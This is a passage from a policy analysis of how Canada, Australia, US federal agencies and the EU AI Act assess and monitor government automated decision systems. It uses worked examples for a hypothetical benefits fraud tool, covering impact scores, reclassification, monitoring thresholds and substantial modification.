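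A department must also update its assessment when the system's functionality or scope changes. The Government of Canada gives examples such as better analytical capabilities, a different population of clients, or use in another service. The department doesn't have to update the assessment for security patches, or for retraining that leaves the system's capabilities and functioning largely the same. This rule seems workable for changes the department makes itself, but it doesn't cover drift, which can make the results worse while the system's functions and official scope stay the same. The department would depend on its scheduled review to catch drift, or on monitoring good enough to prompt an earlier review.

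### What a total can hide

Adding up points lets a low score in one area cancel out a high one elsewhere. In the Canadian tool, data carries a maximum of 55 points, slightly more than the 52 for impact. Imagine a system that gets every possible point for impact and for the type of decision, but none for anything else:

(52 + 8) / 169 = 36%

That is Level II, "moderate impact", and the system is allowed to make decisions without a human. A system with no points in those two areas and full points everywhere else would reach 109 / 169 = 64%, or Level III. Real systems are unlikely to reach either extreme, since answers in different areas tend to be correlated. But severe effects on people aren't enough to put a system in Level III, because it also needs about 26 points for things such as complicated data or an algorithm that is hard to explain.

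This fits poorly with the Directive's own descriptions of the levels. The 2023 text associates Level IV with effects that are often "irreversible and perpetual", and Level II with effects likely to be reversible and short-term. A system could match the description of Level IV but score as Level II, and the score determines the department's duties. One remedy would be to set a minimum level for the worst answers, so that a system with a very high impact on health, for example, could never fall below Level III, no matter how well its data is managed.

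Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *CIMM* (2023), a reply to a parliamentary question, lists seven of the department's assessments. At least five were at Level II, including those for tools that help process overseas visitor visas and applications from spouses living in Canada. Kaye notes that automated tools in Canadian immigration sometimes influence whether people must separate from their spouses or children. Level II's description of impacts as "likely reversible and short-term" seems to understate that effect. But a tool that only sorts applications for officers probably deserves a lower level than one that refuses them, and the total score combines the seriousness of the effect with the tool's role in the decision.

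### Departments that score themselves

The department that wants to use a system also answers the questions about it, and many of the most heavily weighted topics require judgment. Under the 2025 wording, the team rates possible effects on people's rights, dignity, health and economic interests from "little to no impact" to "very high impact". Two honest teams could disagree about whether a three-week delay in benefits is a moderate or high impact.

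A team that wanted a lower level could easily find the answers that produce it. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), a classroom study that compared several such tools, reports that the Canadian website calculates scores in real time. A team can therefore change an answer and see the effect on its level. Departments are also instructed to choose the lowest-scoring option if they don't know the answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for safeguards it can't confirm, but on risk questions it means that a department that has never looked into a possible harm can score lower than one that has looked and found it.

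The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a model that sorts employment insurance claims gives a raw score of 30, which puts the model at Level I, just below the boundary with Level II. The department probably used an earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, in which the maximum was 126. On that scale the score is 24%, and three more points would have taken the model to Level II, where the Directive requires a peer review. It requires none at Level I, so nobody outside the department had to check the score. Nothing suggests that anyone deliberately kept the score low.

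At higher levels, reviewers use the Government of Canada's *Complete the review checklist* to consider whether the answers are accurate, whether the documents support them and whether any discrepancies point to a different level. This is a good safeguard, but the department's self-assigned score determines whether the review happens, so a system wrongly rated Level I escapes the review that would catch the error. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, the department also chooses its own reviewers, though from categories set by the Directive. Reviewing a random sample of Level I assessments would take few resources and would give departments a reason to be careful with low scores.

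Publication is another check, but it works only if the published assessments are reasonably complete. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) examined the assessment of a tool that reads employee reviews and found little discussion of why the system might cause harm. It also criticised yes/no questions, such as whether the stakes were very high, that gave departments no room to explain. The government has since fixed part of this with the 2025 version of the questionnaire, which has more detailed questions and more space to describe impacts and mitigation, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

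Giving departments more space to answer doesn't guarantee better answers. By August 2024 they had published 22 assessments, nearly half of them about immigration systems. Benoit Deshaies, who helped oversee the process at the Treasury Board Secretariat, told Kaye that quality had improved but still varied. IT departments had often carried out the early assessments, and Deshaies suggested that technical staff without a background in law or human rights might be poorly equipped to do them.

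Kaye's account of a work permit tool for young people better shows what can be missing. For that tool, the immigration department also published its analysis of effects by gender, age and other characteristics. Will Tao, an immigration lawyer who had sought such documents before with little success, called the publication "unheard of". Lawyers learned from the analysis that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affected how the system categorised applicants. Anyone judging whether the tool was fair, or choosing which groups to compare in monitoring, would need to know that.

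The latest revision, Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), proposed a signed compliance report before launch, partly to verify that departments were following the rules. The signature would make a senior official answerable for a careless assessment, but it wouldn't correct the arithmetic, since an official can truthfully sign a form on which a serious harm produces only a moderate total score.

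### Australia's matrix

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency piloted an AI assurance framework in 2024. The government's AI impact assessment tool has since replaced it, alongside version 2.0 of the policy on responsible use of AI in government, which took effect in December 2025. For each category of risk, an agency rates how likely the harm is and how serious the consequences would be, then uses a matrix to look up the severity for that pair of ratings.

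This avoids the main fault of the Canadian total. If the benefits office rates the risk of discrimination as high and the other risks as low, the high rating stays visible, and clean data can't offset it. The matrix also separates likelihood from impact. The Canadian questions are mostly about what the impact could be, so a rare disaster and a frequent one may get the same answer.

The price is that somebody has to estimate likelihood before the system has run. The categories can also hide large differences. Suppose "unlikely" covers anything from a 5% to a 30% chance in a year, and a "moderate" consequence means that between 100 and 1,000 people go without a week's money. These ranges are invented, but any matrix has to draw lines somewhere. Two tools could then land in the same cell with very different expected harm:

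0.05 × 100 = 5 people a year

0.30 × 1,000 = 300 people a year

The second tool's expected harm is sixty times as large, but it gets the same severity rating. An agency could steer the rating here too, by describing one large problem as several small ones in different categories, each with a low rating, or by lowering a likelihood from "possible" to "unlikely", which is hard to disprove before launch.

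A likelihood rating becomes easier to disprove after launch, and an agency could use this to set a monitoring threshold. Suppose the benefits office rates it "unlikely" that a valid claimant will wait more than two weeks, and defines that in writing as fewer than 5 in 1,000 flagged claims. In the first three months, the tool flags 2,000 claims and 30 valid claimants wait longer. The rate is 15 in 1,000, three times the limit, so the office has to change the likelihood rating and look up the severity again. Without a written limit, the office could keep rating the harm "unlikely" for years.

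### Two tools that return to the assessment

Canada and Australia decide most of the oversight before launch, while other public-sector tools put more weight on what happens after launch. The UK AI Risk Management Toolkit combines a risk assessment workbook with a monitoring dashboard. Keeping the two together makes it easier for a team to notice when a risk it rated as low starts to show up in the results, although the dashboard still needs thresholds.

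The Council on Criminal Justice, a US think tank, is more specific about when to reassess. Its March 2026 framework calls for annual reassessment of systems that pose a substantial risk. It also calls for reassessment when a system changes, an agency widens its scope, or performance problems appear. Reassessing after performance problems covers drift, which Canada's change triggers miss.

Reassessment can lower a tier as well as raise it, and the party that benefits from a lower tier often makes the decision. US federal agencies can also decide that a use presumed to be high-impact is not, while the EU AI Act limits this discretion by listing high-risk uses in the law itself. If a police department uses a face-matching tool, the Council's performance trigger should in principle counter the temptation to choose a lower tier, since a rise in false matches would require a new assessment. But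 the department would first have to write down how many false matches amount to a performance problem.

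## US federal agencies: the 2025 rules for high-impact AI

Canadian departments add up points to find a system's impact level, while US federal agencies mostly have to decide whether the AI's output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. If it does, the use is high-impact, and the agency must follow seven minimum practices or stop using the AI. None of the seven is required for other uses.

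The rules come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run. Its director, Russell Vought, issued them on 3 April 2025 in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memorandum usually called M-25-21. It replaced M-24-10, the Biden administration's March 2024 memorandum, which had a similar test but used two labels, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting". M-25-21 doesn't cover national security systems, and intelligence agencies don't have to follow the seven practices.

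### The "principal basis" test

For a use of AI to be high-impact, its effect on people must be legal, material, binding or significant. The effect can concern civil rights and privacy, access to things like housing, credit and jobs, access to critical government services, health and safety, critical infrastructure, or strategic assets. Vought writes that a use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision.

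M-25-21 also lists fifteen categories of use that agencies should presume to be high-impact, from patient diagnosis to facial recognition by police. One covers government benefits, including fraud detection, so the benefits office's tool would probably be presumed high-impact if the office were a US federal agency. To overturn the presumption, an official has to explain in writing to the agency's chief AI officer why the use doesn't meet the definition of high-impact. The agency must publish a summary of the reasons, and OMB can ask for the full version.

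The presumption covers only AI that "serves as a principal basis" for a decision, so the office could instead argue that the presumption never applied to its tool and that it has nothing to overturn or explain.

Whether the tool is high-impact also depends on which decision the office considers, and M-25-21 doesn't settle which one counts. Staff decide whether a flagged claim is fraudulent, so the tool is arguably not a principal basis for refusing to pay. But the flag alone determines who waits for a manual check. If the office treats that delay as the decision, and late rent money as a significant effect, the tool is high-impact.

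### What the agency has to write down

Most of the seven practices contain a qualification that leaves part of the duty to the agency.

| Practice | What the agency must do | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before launch | Run tests that reflect real-world outcomes, and plan how to reduce risks | The test method, if it cannot see the code, model or data |
| Impact assessment | Complete one before launch and update it periodically | How often to update it |
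| Ongoing monitoring | Test the AI and have people review it for adverse impacts | What is "feasible" |
| Training | Train operators to interpret the output and act on it | How often |
| Human oversight | Provide suitable oversight and a fail-safe | Whether a fail-safe is "practicable" |
| Appeals | Offer a timely human review and a chance to appeal | When this is "appropriate" |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment | Where this is "appropriate" |

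The impact assessment is the most complete record. In it, the agency states the system's intended purpose and its expected benefit compared with the agency's current process, supported by "specific metrics or qualitative analysis". The agency also describes the data, the costs, the possible effects on privacy and civil rights, and the schedule for reassessment. An independent reviewer from the agency who did not help develop the system comments on the assessment. The person accepting the risk receives these comments and signs the assessment.

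Comparing the tool with the current process is valuable because it records a baseline before launch. The benefits office might list its 5% from random checks and the 30% it expects from the tool. But "qualitative analysis" is also acceptable, so the official could end up signing for an unmeasured risk if the office gives no figures and writes only that the tool will help staff focus on suspicious claims.

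### "An appropriate level"

After launch, monitoring must be able to detect unforeseen circumstances and changes to the system, its setting or its data, a requirement broad enough to cover both drift and updates from a provider. An agency also needs a plan to stop using high-impact AI that is "not performing at an appropriate level", and it must stop if it can't properly reduce the risks.

M-25-21 doesn't require anyone to state that level as a number. Suppose the share of flagged claims that prove fraudulent falls from 30% to 12%. The tool still does better than random checks, but its hit rate is less than half of what the office expected. A manager could call 12% appropriate or inappropriate without contradicting the memorandum. To resume use, the agency has to comply with the memorandum, but the memorandum sets no performance level, so an office whose paperwork was already complete might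 not know what to fix.

Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, found that M-24-10 required continuous monitoring, while M-25-21 lets agencies decide how often and how thoroughly to reassess. The newer memorandum also dropped the requirement for plain-language public notice, people's right to opt out of some AI decisions, and specific duties to reduce discrimination. Langevin accepts that a hospital system and a benefits system need different risk criteria, but worries that agencies will also follow different procedures depending on how much money and expertise they have.

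OMB could help agencies that lack expertise. GAO (2026) found that OMB's AI guidance did not fully address eight of ten privacy challenges that experts had identified. According to ExecutiveGov, GAO asked OMB for more guidance on setting performance metrics and evaluating and auditing models. These recommendations are about privacy, but a method for choosing metrics would be useful for other goals too.

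### Modifications, pilots and waivers

An agency must state in its impact assessment how it will reassess the system after a significant modification. Vought defines this as an update to the AI or its conditions of use that changes the AI's impact enough to make earlier evaluations, training or documents misleading. EU law uses the similar term "substantial modification".

This covers more than Canada's rule does, because a change in performance or context can be enough to require reassessment. If new benefit rules bring in thousands of self-employed claimants, the office's old tests may become misleading even though the model is the same. It is less clear whether slow drift counts, because the definition starts with "an update" and fraudsters change their methods without announcing it. When a provider updates the model, the office may have to test the new version just to find out whether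 it is significantly different and so requires reassessment.

A pilot is exempt from the minimum practices if it is limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer has certified it. The agency should still apply the practices where practicable and let people opt in or out when possible. The rules set no maximum number of people or months. Amsterdam's welfare pilot might well have qualified for this exemption, though Canada's rules would not have exempted it.

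An agency can also waive one or more practices for a particular system if its chief AI officer finds in writing that following them would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must make this decision personally, report it to OMB within 30 days and reconfirm it every year. FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) quotes the same wording for this standard from the Biden-era policy of 2024, although Langevin calls the 2025 standard more permissive.

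Agencies have hardly used waivers. In autumn 2025, FedScoop found no approved waivers reported in the roughly 20 agency compliance plans it reviewed. By April 2026, the Department of Energy had one, which exempted a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review. But Energy had classed the tool as not high-impact, so it shouldn't have needed a waiver. Perhaps waivers are rare because it is easier to reclassify a system as not high-impact, which removes all seven practices. A waiver removes only the practices it names and needs a new justification every year.

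### The deadline of 3 April 2026

Agencies had 365 days to document the minimum practices for their high-impact uses or "safely discontinue" those uses. They had longer than that to prepare, because M-24-10 had already contained many of the same practices. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what happened, based on questions to 28 agencies and on their AI use case inventories, the annual lists of AI uses that most agencies must publish.

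| Agency | What it did or said | What was missing or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs (VA) | Completed nine compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses | Moved four more back to pre-deployment or retired them, which made them exempt |
| NASA | Said that its one high-impact use had proper guardrails | Monitoring protocols unfinished, independent review not completed |
| Labor | Said it had paused or discontinued any use that fell short | Listed only one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information |
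| State | Retired one of three high-impact uses | No information about appeals for the other two |
| Energy | Reclassified its two deployed high-impact uses, both Microsoft Copilot products, as not high-impact | Did not respond to FedScoop |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Reclassified a records management system as not high-impact | Its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet all the requirements |
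| General Services Administration | Said it had not had to terminate any use | Inventory did not sort uses by risk |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services (HHS), Justice, Homeland Security (DHS) | Did not respond | No updated inventory |

The deadline seems to have had some effect at VA. Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026) found in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* that 94 of VA's deployed high-impact entries in the government-wide 2025 inventory had no information about potential impacts. That equals the 90 uses VA later documented plus the four it moved, so VA apparently addressed all 94.

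NASA's answer is harder to accept because its spokesperson said the guardrails were in place, while its inventory listed monitoring protocols as still in development. If the system was in full operation, NASA should have stopped using it on 3 April.

DHS did not publish its update until July. By then it had more than 50 high-impact uses at various stages, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). One was a licence-plate tool that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had put into operation in September 2025. In the new inventory, ICE moved the tool back to the pilot stage without giving a reason and deleted its entries about safeguards, which had all read "in-progress". The move may reflect a real reduction in the tool's use, but it also put the tool in the only stage of active use exempt from the minimum practices.

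### What the inventories record about monitoring

The government-wide inventory grew from 2,133 entries in 2024 to 3,611 in 2025. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that 12% of the 2025 entries were high-impact, compared with roughly 16% under the older labels in 2024. Agencies had to answer the 2025 question about monitoring only for deployed high-impact uses.

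Das and colleagues matched 2024 and 2025 entries for the same AI uses, but agencies had to answer the monitoring question in both years for only 26 of these uses. Agencies answered it for 25 in 2024 and for 17 in 2025, when nine earlier answers were missing and one was new. The sample is small, OMB had changed the response options, and an answer could simply be "no". The figures therefore measure what agencies disclosed, and the number of uses they actually monitored could be higher or lower.

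Even complete answers would be of limited use. In 2024, OMB asked agencies whether they had a process to monitor performance and changes in impact. The 2025 inventory has 36 fields, and none is for a metric, a baseline or a value at which the agency would act. OMB also asked in 2024 whether documentation such as performance metrics was available for review within the agency, but it dropped this question in 2025. Only 17% of the 2024 entries reported complete documentation, and another 32% reported limited documentation.

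EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) reports GAO's February finding that the DHS inventory contained the required information. The article also reports that the entries contain little about how well immigration enforcement tools perform. DHS could meet the inventory requirements without performance figures because they are not required.

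One of those tools was Hurricane Score, which ICE had used since 2019 to rate, from one to five, how likely noncitizens were to disappear while their cases were pending. Its 2024 entry listed false positives and bias as risks, and error analysis and performance monitoring as ICE's way of dealing with both. The 2025 entry listed only false positives as a risk. ICE retired the tool in July 2026. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings Institution researcher, told FedScoop: "My guess is it didn't actually help them in the way that they intended." She may be right, but the inventory has no field for how accurate the scores were, or whether their accuracy had fallen below a limit.

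### Two readings of reclassification

Das and colleagues also traced 272 uses that agencies had labelled rights-impacting or safety-impacting in 2024. A year later, agencies labelled 228 of them high-impact, 16 "presumed high-impact but determined not", and 28 not high-impact. So the seven practices did not apply to 44 of them, about one in six. Agencies had to justify only the "presumed" label, and they gave no reason for 18 of the 28 uses they labelled not high-impact.

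Some of these changes may be correct. Vought acknowledges that AI can be part of a sensitive process without its output being a principal basis for the decision. Energy's Copilot products are a plausible example, since an assistant that drafts emails and summarises documents rarely determines anyone's rights. Agencies may also have applied the high-impact label too widely at first. In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, advised that several common uses of AI in hiring are generally not high-impact, even when the AI helps to evaluate applicants. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) quotes an OPM official as saying that "overly cautious" agencies had been treating any use of AI in hiring as high-impact. OPM argues that if an official independently reviews the data and reasoning before adopting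 the AI's work, that review provides the justification for the decision.

The argument is reasonable if the review is genuine. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objects that AI summaries and recommendations about a job candidate will pretty clearly influence who gets hired, yet agencies could use them without following the minimum practices. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policies, told FedScoop that it "can be really hard to tell" whether AI is a principal basis for a decision. Friedler thinks it would be much easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That question would be clearer, but it could bring many trivial uses under the rules.

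It is often impossible to tell from the written reasons which reading is right. In the 2025 inventory, 110 entries were "presumed high-impact but determined not". Das and colleagues found only 69 different texts among the 109 that gave a justification. All 32 from the Justice Department used the same sentence, which only restated that the output was not a principal basis. The Bureau of Prisons did not class PATTERN, a tool that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending, as high-impact, but another part of the Justice Department did. At DHS, Customs and Border Protection downgraded a traveller identity tool without explanation and erased the safeguard information it had already filled in, although applying the definition correctly did not require this.

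In 2024, HHS listed a tool that would recommend which reports about the safety of migrant children staff should prioritise. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'* describes a very similar tool in the 2025 inventory that only extracts data from the reports and checks whether they are complete. HHS determined that this tool was not high-impact. The lower classification makes sense if the department really removed the ranking function. If it only removed the word "prioritization" from the entry, the children face the same risk with fewer safeguards.

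Someone outside the team running a system can sometimes challenge its classification. The Small Business Administration had reported no high-impact uses, but its inspector general found that the inventory omitted a pilot meant to detect fraud in pandemic loans. Managers said the pilot was not high-impact. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the inspector general disagreed in September 2026 and recommended a better process for identifying high-impact uses. The agency accepted the recommendation.

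An agency could also settle part of the argument by experiment. For example, an AI tool might recommend 100 job applicants, of whom officials who can't see the recommendations would shortlist 40. If officials who can see the recommendations shortlist 80 of the same applicants, the tool has doubled those applicants' chances. It would then be hard to argue that the officials' independent review is the whole justification for their choices, even if they read the files carefully. If both groups shortlist about 40, OPM's reading looks much stronger for that tool.

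## The EU AI Act: thresholds and monitoring plans for high-risk systems

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, lists high-risk uses in the law itself, whereas US agencies decide for themselves whether a use of AI is high-impact. Whether a system falls under the EU list depends mainly on the purpose its provider gives it. The Act's first major revision, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed most of the high-risk rules. The rules for benefits and credit scoring now start on 2 December 2027.

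The Act comes closer to requiring a numerical threshold than NIST or the White House does, because providers will have to define metrics and thresholds before they test a high-risk system. But the provider still chooses the values, and the duties become vaguer once the system is in use. Suppose the benefits office is in an EU country and has bought its fraud tool from a company.

### How the intended purpose sets the tier

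Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. One entry covers AI that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. Another covers credit scoring of individuals, with an exception for detecting financial fraud. The benefits entry has no such exception, so a tool that looks for fraudulent benefit claims is probably high-risk.

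The provider defines a system's intended purpose in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The Act exempts some preparatory systems that pose no significant risk, so a provider might describe its tool as only sorting claims for caseworkers. But the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, and a tool that scores claimants from their personal data almost certainly profiles them. The tool would therefore still be high-risk even if a person reviewed every flagged claim, whereas a US agency could use that review to argue that the output isn't a principal basis for the decision. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasons and register the system, although the Omnibus reduced the information it has to register.

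### The threshold before launch

Under Article 9, as amended and published on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the provider must manage risk continuously throughout the system's life. It must identify and estimate foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, take measures against them, and take account of what it later learns from monitoring. Any remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". The article doesn't specify who judges this, so in practice the provider does.

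Before launch, the provider must also test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. The Act doesn't define a probabilistic threshold. One sensible reading is a minimum value combined with a degree of confidence. The company could decide in advance that at least 25% of flagged claims must prove fraudulent, with 95% confidence. It then runs the tool on past claims and finds 120 frauds among 400 flagged claims. The share p is 0.30, and the lowest value reasonably consistent with the data is about

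p − 1.645 × √(p(1 − p) / n) = 0.30 − 1.645 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 400) = 0.26

where n is the number of flagged claims. The tool passes. If the company had found 30 frauds among 100 flagged claims, the share would again be 30%, but the lower value would be 0.22 and the tool would fail. Another provider could read the same words as allowing a plain 25% minimum with no confidence level, and then both tests would pass.

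Defining the threshold before testing stops the company from choosing a limit to fit the result, but the company can still choose an easy one. For most Annex III systems, the provider also carries out the conformity assessment, the formal check that a system meets the Act's requirements. The European Parliament and Council note that within Annex III, outside assessment bodies are currently relevant only to biometric systems. A national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, can examine the company's file later, but by then the tool may have been in use for years.

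Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. If the office dismisses half the staff who check claims and valid claimants wait three weeks, better software would hardly help, so the office would have to set its own limit for that risk.

### What declared accuracy tells the office

Under Article 15, a high-risk system must have an appropriate level of accuracy throughout its life, and the provider must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe known circumstances that could affect accuracy and, when appropriate, the system's performance for particular groups. The Omnibus did not change either article, so both are still accurate in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER III*, a law firm's older copy of the high-risk chapter.

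A declared figure gives the office a baseline before it has any results of its own. But the figure may not suit the office's claimants. Suppose the company tested the tool on 10,000 claims, of which 500 were fraudulent. The tool flagged 300 of the frauds and 700 of the 9,500 valid claims, so the company declares that 30% of flagged claims prove fraudulent. In the office's own district, only 200 claims in 10,000 are fraudulent. If the tool works exactly as well there, it will again catch 60% of frauds and wrongly flag 7.37% of valid claims:

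fraudulent claims flagged = 0.60 × 200 = 120

valid claims flagged = 0.0737 × 9,800 ≈ 722

share that proves fraudulent = 120 / (120 + 722) ≈ 14%

That is less than half the declared figure, although the model is no worse than in the test. An office that treated 30% as its baseline would raise an alarm in the first month and might blame the company. The company could prevent this by also declaring the 60% and the 7.37%, because those rates carry over better to a district with less fraud. The Act leaves the choice of metric to the provider, but it requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, which might eventually make such declarations easier to compare.

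### Who holds the data

| Party | What it holds | What it must pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Company (provider) | Design, training data, test results, monitoring plan | Declared accuracy and instructions to the office; serious incidents to the authority |
| Benefits office (deployer) | Claims, results of checks, waiting times, complaints, any logs it controls | Relevant observations to the company; risks and serious incidents to the company and the authority |
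| Market surveillance authority | Incident reports, rights assessments, documents it has requested | Documents that public bodies protecting fundamental rights need for their work |
| Claimant | Knowledge of what the delay did to them | Nothing, but the office must tell them about the AI, and they can complain |

The company has to monitor the tool for as long as it is in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 72* page, it must follow a written monitoring plan and actively and systematically collect and analyse performance data to check whether the tool still complies. The data "may be provided by deployers" or come from other sources. According to the Commission's *Article 26* page, the office, as the deployer, must monitor the tool using the instructions for use and inform the company "where relevant".

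Neither article clearly obliges the office to send its results every month, so the company could have to analyse data that the office may not be required to supply. A contract can fix this, for example by requiring the office to send monthly counts of flagged claims, confirmed frauds and frauds found in random checks. These counts contain little or no personal data, so they should be easier to share than the logs.

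If the office has reason to think that the tool, used as instructed, presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the company and the authority without undue delay and suspend use. This is the closest the Act comes to setting a monitoring threshold for deployers. The Act takes the term "presenting a risk" from EU product law, where it refers to potential harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the intended purpose. The office would have to decide for itself whether a three-week wait for rent money exceeds what is reasonable and acceptable.

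A company could make this decision easier by writing a limit into the instructions, since the office has to base its monitoring on them. If they contain none, the office needs its own limit. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from an association of privacy professionals, says a deployer's evidence of human oversight should include a named reviewer, an intervention trigger and an escalation route. Companies often point to an organisational chart instead.

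The office must keep the automatically generated logs it controls for a period that suits the tool's purpose, and for at least six months. That minimum may be too short for a fraud tool. If an investigation takes nine months, the office could learn that the tool was wrong after deleting the logs. It should probably keep them until most investigations have finished, as far as data protection law allows.

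### Serious incidents and slow decline

When a serious incident occurs, the deployer must immediately inform the provider first, and then any importer or distributor and the authorities. Under Article 73, the provider must normally report the incident to the authority within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Under the Omnibus, the report goes to the Commission's AI Office for some systems built on the provider's own general-purpose model.

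A serious incident can be a death, serious harm to someone's health, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. If the tool turned out to discriminate unlawfully against disabled claimants, the company might have to report it even if no single event had revealed the problem. A fall in the hit rate from 30% to 14% probably wouldn't qualify, and the company would have to find it through its own monitoring. If the company then had reason to think the tool no longer complied with the Act, Article 20 would require it to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the tool immediately. Whether 14% amounts to non-compliance depends largely on the accuracy the company declared and the threshold it chose before launch.

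Discrimination is hard to detect without data about the groups affected, and the office may not be allowed to use information such as ethnicity or disability. The Omnibus now permits deployers to process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. Previously, the Act gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems. Deployers are not required to use the permission, and they must delete the data once they have corrected the bias. Deletion protects privacy but makes long-term monitoring harder. Amsterdam's tool, for example, developed a new bias after the city corrected the first one. An office that had deleted its data by then would have to collect them again to detect the new bias.

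### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Some deployers must also assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty covers public bodies such as the benefits office, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Recital 96* page gives education, healthcare, social services and housing as examples of public services.

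The European Commission's *Article 27* page sets out what the assessment contains:

- the process in which the office will use the tool
- how long and how often it will use the tool
- the groups of people likely to be affected
- the specific risks of harm to them
- the arrangements for human oversight
- what the office will do if a risk materialises, including internal governance and complaints

The last item could easily include a threshold, such as the limit of 5 in 1,000 flagged claims in the Australian example, but the Act doesn't require one. The office could satisfy the list by writing that it will return to random checks if valid claimants wait more than two weeks, without specifying how many claimants would have to wait that long.

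The office sends the results to the market surveillance authority on a standard template and, as a public body, registers a summary in an EU database. It doesn't have to wait for the authority's approval. It must update the assessment if it "considers" that one of the elements has changed. The Act sets no fixed review date, so an office that never looks for changes could keep the same assessment for years. Canada's directive is better on this point because it requires scheduled monitoring.

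The Omnibus lets the office reuse relevant parts of the data protection impact assessment, which EU privacy law may already require, in its fundamental rights impact assessment. This saves work, but the two assessments are about different things. A data protection assessment might describe in detail who can see a claimant's bank details but not mention how long the claimant waits for money. Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025) argue in *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* that AI can affect more rights than the 23 identified in the Act. If they are right, copying from the narrower data protection assessment is a poor way to identify the others.

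Outside bodies could check the assessments. The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions (ENNHRI, 2025) warns that opacity, complexity and cross-border use can make it hard for rights bodies to monitor AI. The Act gives these bodies access to documents, and the Omnibus now routes their requests through the market surveillance authority. This may help a small equality body, because the authority can obtain documents from the company or the office, but a slow authority could hold up an investigation.

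### When a change requires a new assessment

The Act calls a significant change a "substantial modification". Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces the definition in Article 3(23), which the Omnibus left unchanged. The definition covers a change after launch that the provider did not foresee or plan in its first conformity assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance.

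After a substantial modification, the system needs a new conformity assessment, even if the same deployer keeps using it. For the fraud tool, the company would have to repeat its own assessment and show that the new version meets the Act's requirements, so re-baselining alone would not be enough.

Planned changes can avoid a new assessment. Under the rule, quoted in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, if a system continues to learn after launch, changes to it and its performance are not a substantial modification as long as the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The company might write that the tool will learn from confirmed frauds every month, and that the share of flagged claims that prove fraudulent will stay between 25% and 45%. A rise to 33% in March would then not require a new assessment. A fall to 21% in April would be outside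 the plan, and the company would have to consider whether the tool still complied.

The range in such a plan therefore works much like a monitoring threshold. But the Act doesn't limit how wide the range can be, so a company could try to plan for any accuracy between 5% and 95%. A market surveillance authority might object that 5% accuracy isn't "appropriate", but only after seeing the file. In the US, the Food and Drug Administration reviews comparable plans for medical devices before it authorises the devices, while the company in this example approves its own plan.

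The rule is less clear for a tool that doesn't learn by itself but is retrained every month by the company's engineers. The exception in Article 43(4) mentions only systems that continue to learn. But the definition of substantial modification excludes any change that the provider planned in the first assessment, so planned monthly retraining seems to be exempt too. The Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, and it would be useful for them to address this question.

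Deployers can also modify a system. The software vendor Sysart's *Substantial modification AI system changes EU AI Act* advises companies to evaluate every model update, prompt change and adjustment to document retrieval. For the fraud tool, a change to the decision cutoff might need the same evaluation. If the instructions let the office choose a cutoff between 0.5 and 0.7, a change within that range is planned. If the office lowers it to 0.3 and the tool starts flagging a third of all valid claims, that may well be a substantial modification, which would make the office the tool's provider, with all of a provider's duties.

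The office would then need information that only the company has. Under the Omnibus, the original provider must supply sufficient technical documentation, describe known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. Authorities can fine a provider that refuses. However, these duties don't apply if the provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. If the office had instead bought a general text-analysis tool with such a restriction in its terms and used it to rank claims, it would have the duties of a provider but no right under this rule to the information it needs to fulfil them.

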